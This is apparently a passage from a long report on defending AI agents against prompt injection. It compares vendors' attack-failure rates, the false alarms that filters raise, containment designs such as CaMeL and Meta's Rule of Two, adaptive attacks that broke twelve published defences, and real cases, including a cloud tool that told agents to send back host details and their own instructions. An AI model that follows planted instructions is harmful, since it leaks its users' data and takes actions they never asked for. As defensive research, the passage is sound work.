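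The case for training looks strong when a company's models are compared on the same test, which is a fair comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of OpenAI's indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Astra failed on 0.21%, an eighteenfold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. In another OpenAI test, agents on a browsing task came across a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

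However, newer models are not always better at resisting attacks. VentureBeat notes that on an earlier OpenAI test, the share of attacks resisted fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. A model that is more capable in other areas can also be less robust. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol scored best on OpenAI's medical benchmarks and worst on indirect injection. Within the GPT-6 generation, Sol fails about fourteen times as often as Astra, if OpenAI's September and October tests were equally hard. A developer who pays for Astra would then lose most of its protection if a reseller secretly substituted Sol.

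Comparisons between companies are much less reliable because their tests differ. Anthropic's 31.5% comes from an attacker that adjusted its approach to the model's behaviour, worked only in browsers and faced no safeguards. OpenAI's 0.21% is an average over attacks from GPT-Red, the same system it used to train Astra, so it may understate Astra's vulnerability to other attacks. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't establish that Claude was 150 times easier to attack.

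Gray Swan's test is a better check because an outside company collected the attacks. Even with safeguards on, the attacks had an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts. By the repeated-attempts formula, that means at least 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate on OpenAI's own test. The attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. A determined attacker would probably do better, and independent researchers have broken other trained defences by adapting their attacks to them.

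The meaning of Fable 5's 0.41% figure depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 tries worked, the coding agent was nearly safe from that attacker.

Readers of the same system card can disagree. Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both can be right, because a model can improve on one kind of task and get worse on another.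 The most useful figure for a developer is the one closest to the product, such as browser results for a browsing agent. The probability of a real break-in also depends on how often attackers try and what the agent can access, so none of these rates measures it directly.

### False alarms

A filter could catch every injection by blocking every email. What makes filtering difficult is that nearly all the text it screens is harmless.

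Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails, 10 of which contain an injection. Its filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. If the filter deletes what it flags, about 100 customers get no reply. If Maria has to approve each flagged message, she will soon learn to click "allow" without reading. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, but with the same classifier this usually means raising the threshold, which lets more injections through.

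Long tasks make this worse, because the repeated-attempts formula also applies to the defender's mistakes. An agent that makes 200 harmless tool calls, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 87% chance of at least one interruption. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 18%. An agent that false alarms stop in most of its long tasks has lost much of the freedom this approach was meant to preserve.

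Anthropic faces the same trade-off with its misuse filters, which screen for users seeking dangerous help, not for injections. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests and that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, though the filters still blocked some harmless uses as a precaution.

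Anthropic also made each alarm less disruptive. When a filter triggered, Fable 5 passed the question to a less capable model, so the user still got an answer. Maria's developer could similarly have a model with no access to the firm's files summarise flagged emails. After a false alarm, Maria would get a less helpful draft, but the customer would still get a reply.

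## The case for limiting what a deceived model can do

Training and filters still let some attacks through. A developer can wait for a better model, or accept that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and design the rest of the application to limit the harm. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues for the second approach, because even a filter that catches 99% of attacks gets "a failing grade" in application security.

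Limits written in ordinary code hold no matter how an attacker words the injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against injections that adapted to each one, and CaMeL, which relies on such limits, was the most effective overall. It also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models, which is the main argument against this approach.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), advised companies in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* to treat every model as an insider who could make a mistake or be compromised, even without being malicious, and to contain it from the start. He notes that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's action to particular training data or weights. He therefore argues that a provider's assurances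 don't relieve a company of responsibility for what the model does with the company's data.

The controls on what a model can access and do must therefore sit outside the model. Nadella traces this to a principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanism that enforces its permissions. An authorised person should also be able to stop a model mid-task, and every significant action should leave a record that the model can't tamper with. Models can usefully check each other, but a company that relies on this may end up with "nested black boxes". Nadella doesn't estimate how much less useful containment would make a model, and Microsoft sells security products, so it would benefit if companies followed his advice. The designs that researchers have built and measured are a better test of the argument.

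### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the combination that lets an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content the attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Maria's assistant has all three because it can open the firm's files, read mail from strangers, and write replies.

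The theft is possible only if the assistant can access files such as the client list, reads text in which strangers can plant instructions, and can send data out of the office. The developer can prevent it by removing whichever of these the product needs least, without having to recognise attacks.

A web address can carry data out, which is easy to overlook. If the assistant can open any address, it can open one that contains a client's name, and whoever runs that website can then read the name in the server's records. The name can also leak if the summary includes a picture that Maria's mail program loads from an address the model wrote. Having Maria approve each reply does not prevent either leak.

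Theft is not the only possible harm. An assistant that deletes the firm's calendar or pays a false invoice has sent no private data to anyone. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases as well. Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of the following within one session:

- A: process untrustworthy input
- B: have access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: change something or communicate with the outside

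An agent that needs all three must not work on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like Maria's. Without A, the assistant would read mail only from trusted senders, but a builder depends on enquiries from strangers. Without B, it would have no access to the real inbox, which would make it useful only for testing. The remaining option is to restrict C, so the assistant sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Maria's draft-only setting does this if the developer has also blocked the web-address route and Maria checks the attachment.

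An agent can also change configuration during a session. It could research building regulations on the open web with no access to the firm's files, then permanently lose its web connection before opening the files to prepare an estimate. Text planted on a website might still make the estimate wrong, but the agent couldn't send the files out.

The rule is coarse because it counts abilities over a whole session. Once the assistant has read the stranger's email, Maria must check even a reply that sends a regular customer their own invoice. A finer design would track each piece of data separately.

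### One request through CaMeL

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The application stores the quarantined model's output under a name, and the privileged model can refer to the output by that name without reading it, for instance to ask the application to display a summary.

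In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Debenedetti and colleagues found and closed a gap in this scheme. If the quarantined model has to find the address for a reply, a planted instruction can make it return the attacker's address. The sequence of actions stays the same, but the document goes to the wrong person. Their system, CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), therefore also tracks the data.

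Suppose Maria asks her assistant to find the latest enquiry about a kitchen extension and send the customer a brochure. The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the available tools. Before anything opens an email, it writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, roughly like this:

```
email    = find_latest_email("kitchen extension")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the customer's address", email)
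reply    = ask_quarantined_model("Write a short, friendly answer", email)
brochure = get_file("brochure.pdf")
send_email(to=address, text=reply, attachment=brochure)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line:

1. It fetches the stranger's email and attaches two labels, one for the source of the text and one for the people who may read it.
2. The quarantined model reads the email, including the hidden paragraph, and may be completely deceived. It can only return a value, though, and the interpreter accepts nothing as `address` that doesn't have the form of an email address.
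3. The address and the reply inherit the email's labels, because the program derived them from it.
4. The interpreter fetches the brochure, whose label allows anyone to read it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter gives the proposed call and all its labels to a policy, a small function that answers "allow" or "deny". The policy for this tool allows only trusted recipients. The address came from a stranger's email, so the interpreter asks Maria.

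If Maria approves, the stranger gets a brochure. The hidden paragraph may have changed the address or the wording of the reply, but it couldn't add the client list because the program has no code that opens that list.

The labels also allow some actions that the Willison–Bista rule would forbid. If the label on an invoice names the customer as a permitted reader, the assistant can use the invoice in a reply to that customer but not in a reply to the stranger. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of label as protecting data in CaMeL, and the separation of the models as protecting the sequence of actions.

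*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a formal model to show why an agent needs both a fixed plan and labels that record where text came from. In one example without labels, the quarantined model writes a reply with access to private notes. An injection can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. With labels, the system blocks the reply because the model computed it from private notes. It also blocks the reply when there is no attack, because the labels don't record whether the text reveals anything private.

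### The cost in completed tasks

*AgentDojo* is a benchmark of 97 tasks, including email, banking and travel bookings, with 629 security test cases. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of its attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Other researchers later confirmed the security result but found a much larger drop in the share of tasks completed.

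In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Switching on the policy checks cut the share of completed tasks from about 70% to 37.5%. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margin of error is about 27 points either way. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) found a larger drop with their own adaptation of CaMeL, but they used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model that may write poor plans.

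Even without any policies, CaMeL's fixed plan reduces the number of tasks a model completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no policies set. CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to fix its plan before seeing any data. If the kitchen enquiry says "see the attached drawing", an ordinary agent can open the drawing, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes that step. In other failures, the program requested data for one period, received data for another and continued anyway.

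Several groups have tried to reduce the drawbacks of these limits. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose plans can include an explicit command to "endorse" an untrusted value, which raises the value's trust label. For example, if Maria asks the agent to pay an invoice, the plan might endorse the payment amount on it. The privileged model decides on endorsements before it sees any untrusted data, and anyone reviewing the plan can find them.

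SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid's own system, lets the model plan as it goes along but keeps sensitive data out of its hands. When the model opens an invoice, it receives a reference number and a short summary. To send the invoice, it proposes a complete request ρ, which includes the recipient, the document and the session. Trusted software puts ρ into a standard form and computes

h = HMAC(k, ρ),

a short code that nobody can produce without the secret key k. The approval is valid only for this h, so changing the recipient after approval produces a different code, and the program that sends the mail refuses. The approval also expires and works only once.

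A third system, *SPA* (2026), is for agents that keep data from one request to the next. The table shows how these systems did on AgentDojo. The models and selection of tasks differ between rows, so the figures are comparable within a row but only loosely across rows.

| System | Tested by | Tasks completed without the restrictions | Tasks completed with them | Attacks that succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
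| CaMeL, policy checks off or on | Garby and colleagues | 67–71% | 37.5% | None in completed runs |
| CaMeL, adapted | Ma and Schmid | 70.1% | 29.9% | None |
| SecureClaw | Ma and Schmid | 70.1% | 60.8% | 0.64% |
| SPA, data-flow checks off or on | *SPA* | 53% | 29% | None |
| Randori | Garby and colleagues | Not measured | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 runs |

In the SPA evaluation, only four of 949 attacks succeeded when the agent followed a plan written in advance, with no checks on the flow of data. Adding the checks stopped those four, but the agent then completed little more than half as many tasks, mostly because it could no longer pass what it had read to any tool with consequences. A firm might reasonably decide that the added security is worth the lost tasks for payments but not for arranging meetings.

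CaMeLoT reduces a different kind of waste. CaMeL can discover at the last line of a long program that a policy forbids the action, after it has already changed things. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any tool runs, using rules such as

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every possible path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The system simplifies loops to keep the check finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

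Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents work in teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a team of three agents, all running CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction. The coordinator never exposed its privileged model to this text, but it pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers' remedy, sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, stopped the remaining attacks on a team version of AgentDojo. It lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

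*INFUSE* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style control barely changed the attack success rate for agents that use a command line. One likely reason is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so deciding which tools to allow restricts the agent very little. INFUSE also tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a least-privilege policy. Progent reduced the agents' usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of the four models with measurements, whereas Ma and colleagues found that it lowered usefulness by at most 7 points on AgentDojo. The same control can reduce usefulness much more when tools are broad than when they are narrow.

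### Simpler measures

Few developers will write a new interpreter, but they can get some of the protection without one. The simplest measure is a fixed plan. If the developer programs Maria's assistant to always fetch the new messages, summarise them and display the result, no email can add a step. To estimate how much this achieves, Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool that the plan for the task would never include.

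The exception is a plan that lets the data decide which actions to take. In one test task, the agent was asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, using any tool, and an attack succeeded.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and programs an agent can reach. It would keep a deceived coding agent away from the rest of a developer's computer. The security firm Sophos describes agents, including OpenClaw, whose users have to switch the sandbox on themselves. OpenClaw's sandbox is also not a perfect boundary, according to its documentation. Sandboxes are weaker against misuse of access the agent is supposed to have. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a deceived agent can put sensitive data in a plausible email if the sandbox permits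 outgoing mail.

Limits on outgoing connections address this more directly. A developer can restrict mail to known recipients and web requests to a list of sites. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses that come from trusted sources and none that the agent has composed itself, which prevents it from leaking data by putting it in an address. The assistant then can't follow an unfamiliar link, even when a customer has good reason to send one.

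Credentials can be limited in time as well as scope. A token that gives access to one folder for ten minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day, unlike the deployment token that was on a Binance engineer's computer. The time limit doesn't help against an injection that takes effect within those ten minutes.

Almost every design includes human confirmation, usually where the other controls can't decide. It works only if the person reads the request. Willison warns that people who must constantly approve actions start saying yes to everything, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Meta also lists users blindly confirming a warning among the ways its rule can fail.

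Meanwhile, product makers are asking users to confirm fewer actions. Willison reports that Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans now default to "auto mode", in which Claude Code doesn't ask the user about every step. This may remove less protection than it seems to if users weren't reading the questions. A confirmation is most useful when it is rare and specific. Maria is more likely to stop at "Send client-list.xlsx to an address that has never written to you before?" than at the fortieth "Allow this action?" of the morning.

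Somebody has to write good policies for the software to ask only the important questions. Debenedetti and colleagues name this as a limitation of CaMeL. Willison admits that after two decades in application security, he still doesn't fully understand Amazon's permissions system. A small building firm can't be expected to do better, so the developer would have to supply sensible defaults.

### What a formal guarantee covers

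According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL guarantees that the agent can make only the tool calls in a program based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch.

Garby and colleagues give a machine-checked proof of a stronger property for their programming language. If a piece of data is not supposed to influence an outcome, changing the data doesn't change the probability of that outcome, apart from runs that never finish. CaMeL has no such theorem, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it. Its interpreter labels a variable only when the program assigns a value to it. For example, a program might change a variable from "yes" to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable still reads "yes" and has no label, yet anyone who sees it learns something about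 the balance.

Both guarantees depend on correct labels and on checks in front of every tool that matters. If somebody labels the client list as public, the system can send it to the stranger without violating either guarantee.

A correctly configured system can still be misled about the facts. Randori failed twice, both times on a task to read a text file and make the payment it described, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Tracking where data came from can't distinguish a false invoice from a genuine one in the same file, so it can only prevent the false payment by forbidding all payments based on such files, including the ones Maria wants. Garby and colleagues note that four independent systems left the same kinds of case unsolved, which suggests a limit of the method rather than a fault in one design.

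Maria's morning summary has the same weakness, because leaving out a supplier's offer breaks no policy. Meta accepts that its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, and Ma and Schmid do not claim that every action their system allows is one the user intended.

### Agents that can do anything

The strongest objection to strict designs is that they rule out the products people most want. OpenAI's Dots, a personal agent that rivals Meta's Muse, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative through whatever accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Such a general assistant reads strangers' text, holds private data and acts on the world, so it would need constant supervision under the Rule of Two. Meta itself conceded in 2025 that the rule poorly suits some highly sought-after uses, such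 as background agents, where asking the user is disruptive or ineffective.

Users also give such agents vague requests. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. When the user had left the action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list", attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded 87.5% of the time. When the user had named the action, they succeeded at most 63.9% of the time. A strict design can protect the vague tasks by preventing the agent from acting on what it reads, but then the agent often can't do them.

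One reply is that the loss in usefulness from these limits is shrinking. The two strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests lost noticeably less performance from planning in advance than the average. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* extends the method to agents that operate a screen, which seemed to need to check the screen before every click. It relies on the steps in most programs' menus and forms being predictable. SecureClaw lost about nine points on AgentDojo, compared with forty for the adapted CaMeL, but allowed a few attacks to succeed.

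Another reply is that a general agent doesn't need all its powers at once. To book a holiday, it needs the open web and a payment card with a low limit, but not Maria's client list. The developer can run each job in a separate session with only the access it requires, and keep the strictest checks for payments, deletions and messages to strangers.

These replies are less convincing for an agent that acts without being asked. CaMeL derives its trusted plan from the user's request, and when an incoming email prompts the agent to act, there is no such request. The developer can write plans in advance for common events, such as a new enquiry or a changed appointment, and have the agent ask about anything else. Maria would find that useful, but it would do much less for her than an agent that handles whatever comes in.

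## How well defences against prompt injection hold

When an agent accepts any input, its safety depends mostly on the model ignoring instructions from unauthorised people. Researchers disagree about whether a model can ever do this reliably enough to have access to private data and read strangers' text in the same session.

Optimists can cite the laboratories' own figures, such as GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% on OpenAI's test. They can also argue that an agent doesn't have to be perfect, since human assistants fall for tricks too and firms still trust them with their files. But unlike a trick played on a person, a text that fools one firm's assistant could fool the same model in thousands of other offices on the same morning.

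Willison remains a sceptic, and in August discussed an attack on a coding agent in which Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malware. The filter that checks the agent's commands had let the malware start, then blocked the command to stop it. The model never followed a planted instruction, as Willison conceded when a reader objected, so the case concerns filters more than prompt injection. Willison concluded that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox.

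### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one. Ten target prompt injection and two target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies with no interest in making such defences look weak.

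Every attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to working, and kept the best ones to revise. Against agents, the team ran a search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts and a second model to score the results from 1 to 10. For most of the other defences, they used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve the attacking model itself.

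| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
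| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign let through 2%.

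The attacking model got past StruQ, despite its reserved markers, by writing text that sounded like a developer's instructions. This fits Ye and colleagues' evidence that a marker is a weak signal of who is speaking. But in the StruQ test the attacker only had to make the target model print a set phrase, which is a much lesser goal than stealing a client list.

The team also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in 40 challenges and together beat every challenge. On a selection of cases that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded on 69% and the people collectively succeeded on all. A test using only automated attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that a patient person would find.

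These attackers had advantages over the stranger writing to Maria, who learns only whether a reply comes. The search received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They still think filters are worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers. Unlike CaMeL, none of the twelve defences limits what a deceived model can do, so the results provide little evidence about containment.

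Zhan, Fang and colleagues had earlier reported similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Their attacks got past all eight defences the team tested, with success rates above 50%.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a larger contest on newer models. Gray Swan ran it with help from British and American government institutes, and 464 people attacked 13 models from the leading laboratories. An attack counted only if it also hid the hijacking from the user. The contestants made over 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. This low rate could be cited as evidence that model training works, although at least one attack succeeded against every model.

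### One set of tasks, two kinds of attack

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests fixed and adaptive attacks on the same tasks. Seven agents worked through 1,024 web tasks, each containing an injection. If the original injection failed, an attacker revised it and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded against four of the agents. "Answer" goals require only that the agent give the user a particular answer, while "action" goals require it to change something in an application.

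| Model | Original injection | After adaptation | Answer goals, adapted | Action goals, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

After adaptation, Sonnet 5 is the safest of the seven by a wide margin, although it failed four times as often as GPT-5.5 in the first column. A buyer who looked only at that column would choose GPT-5.5.

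Part of the increase could come from trying more often. If every attempt against GPT-5.5 had the original 0.49% chance, at least one of 64 independent attempts would succeed on about 27% of the tasks (1 − 0.9951⁶⁴). If some tasks were easier than others, the figure would be lower. The attacker reached 65%, so the revisions must have made the injections more effective.

Protection was much stronger for actions than for answers. Sonnet 5 let the attacker change something on about one task in thirteen, but gave the attacker's answer on two in five. Maria's summary is an answer, and containment protects it less than any other part of her assistant's work. A false summary usually does less damage than a stolen file. In about 70% of the tasks, the attacker's goal was to change the answer, so the overall rates exaggerate the risk of theft.

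Different models also share weaknesses. Attackers worked on each agent separately but succeeded against all seven on 284 of the tasks, so switching providers would not have protected those tasks.

A comparison between models is fair only if nothing else changes. A test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows why this is difficult. Gray Swan recorded 85 realistic agent sessions and replayed each on the new model from the point where an attacker could add text. The automated attacker had trained against Claude models, so it might be better at fooling Claude than Beam. A model can also behave oddly when it continues a session recorded with a different model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses the problem with the attacker through a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time and lets the attacker adapt.

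### Why more training attacks can help less

Meta SecAlign and StruQ were trained on limited collections of attacks. Laboratories now generate training attacks automatically. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that the variety of training attacks matters more than their number in making a model harder to fool.

He et al. ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models in 560 practice tasks. They kept every injection that worked and used these to train the models in one of two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. Imitation taught it to repeat what it had done when there was no attack. The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks from AgentDojo, one fixed and two that revised their injections over about 250 attempts. The table shows how many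 of the 40 tasks the most successful of these three attacks hijacked. Its last column is for a third generator, which the researchers built themselves.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
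| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith broke into twice as many practice tasks on Qwen3-4B as RL-Hammer and collected 7,132 working attacks to RL-Hammer's 4,282. Yet in three of the four comparisons, training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The comparison included no untrained agents, so these agents were easier to hijack only relative to those trained on the smaller collection.

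The evidence for the reversal is weak. Only the first row has a large gap, and the other three differ by one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, which is too small a difference to test the effect of collection size. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the counts are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The improvement in the last column is more consistent and came from the largest collection, so a large collection does no harm if its attacks differ.

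He et al. think the weaker collections were mostly repetitive. A generator earns a reward whenever an attack works, so it tends to reuse any trick that succeeds, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both generators have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that RL-Hammer could satisfy this measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

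To measure variety of method, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, then condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. They checked how well this dictionary explained a set of attacks that the generators had not produced, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer the score stayed near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, however many attacks it added. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down. PIPETTE's generator receives an extra reward

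r = s(1 − c),

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and c is the extent to which strategies already in the dictionary explain it. Repeating an old trick therefore earns almost nothing extra. Its scores rose to about 0.60 and 0.77.

The complete system also trains the model to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. The results are among the most encouraging so far for model training. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two adaptive attacks hijacked 92.5% of tasks before training and 10% after. On Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70% to 5%. The models kept nearly all their ability to finish ordinary tasks. Under fixed attacks, the trained Qwen3-4B finished 58% of its users' tasks, compared with 37% for the same model inside CaMeL.

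The attacker was a small model with 4 billion weights and had no information about PIPETTE. He and colleagues point out that researchers use "adaptive" both for an attacker who knows the defence and for one who learns from repeated attempts. Theirs only learned from attempts. Results for Meta SecAlign show how much the choice of attacker can matter. Both teams attacked it on AgentDojo with the same family of search methods. Nasr and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks, succeeded 96% of the time. He and colleagues succeeded 12.5% of the time on Llama-8B, but their attacker succeeded only 17.5% of the time against that model with no defence.

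Small samples add further doubt. One of the two adaptive attacks hijacked none of the 40 tasks on the trained Llama-8B. *DefenseComposer* (2026) notes that zero successes in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%. The limit comes from a standard formula for 95% confidence, which for zero successes in n runs reduces to

3.84 / (n + 3.84).

To show that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,800 runs without a success. Even then, the result applies only to the attacks tested.

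*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used teams of agents to attack other models and found that more capable models made better attackers. Gemini 4 Argon converged faster than weaker models on the most promising strategies, and was better at making the attacker's action look like a necessary step in the user's task. Defences that hold against current attacking models will therefore need retesting as models improve.

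### What has happened outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known case in a real product. Cross describes it as a way to extract data through indirect injection without the user doing anything. Its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, shows that a widely used assistant could leak data in this way, but not that criminals used the flaw or that anyone lost data. Fixing one route has not ended the problem. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions another attack that made Copilot reveal a password in August 2026, and the ReLeak methods followed in December.

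In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents them as four versions of one flaw. The security firm Manifold showed that any other extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Claude's extension starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, Claude read them silently.

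This hole is serious, but it isn't prompt injection, because no text deceived the model. A programmer can close it by adding the missing check on the click. Another of the four attacks poisoned an agent's memory, which is much closer to Greshake and colleagues' experiment, in which an assistant copied part of an attack into its own notes. All four were demonstrations by researchers, so they add to the known ways to attack these systems but don't show how often criminals use them.

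However, two reports and the phishing emails that Barracuda found in October establish that criminals are attempting prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents pay in cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. These attempts don't necessarily cause losses, because a hidden instruction on a website may never reach an agent that has both a wallet and permission to use it.

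In the most recent case, a developer found in early December that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was answering ordinary requests with instructions for the AI agent that had sent them. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to send back information that the developer's requests didn't need: the computer's login name, its public internet address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions and tools.

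The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, which suggests that the text came from the service itself. Another user could not reproduce the behaviour. The company then confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It said that a high rate of requests had triggered them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop using prompts for this purpose. The request rate doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since the developer also received the text after a single request.

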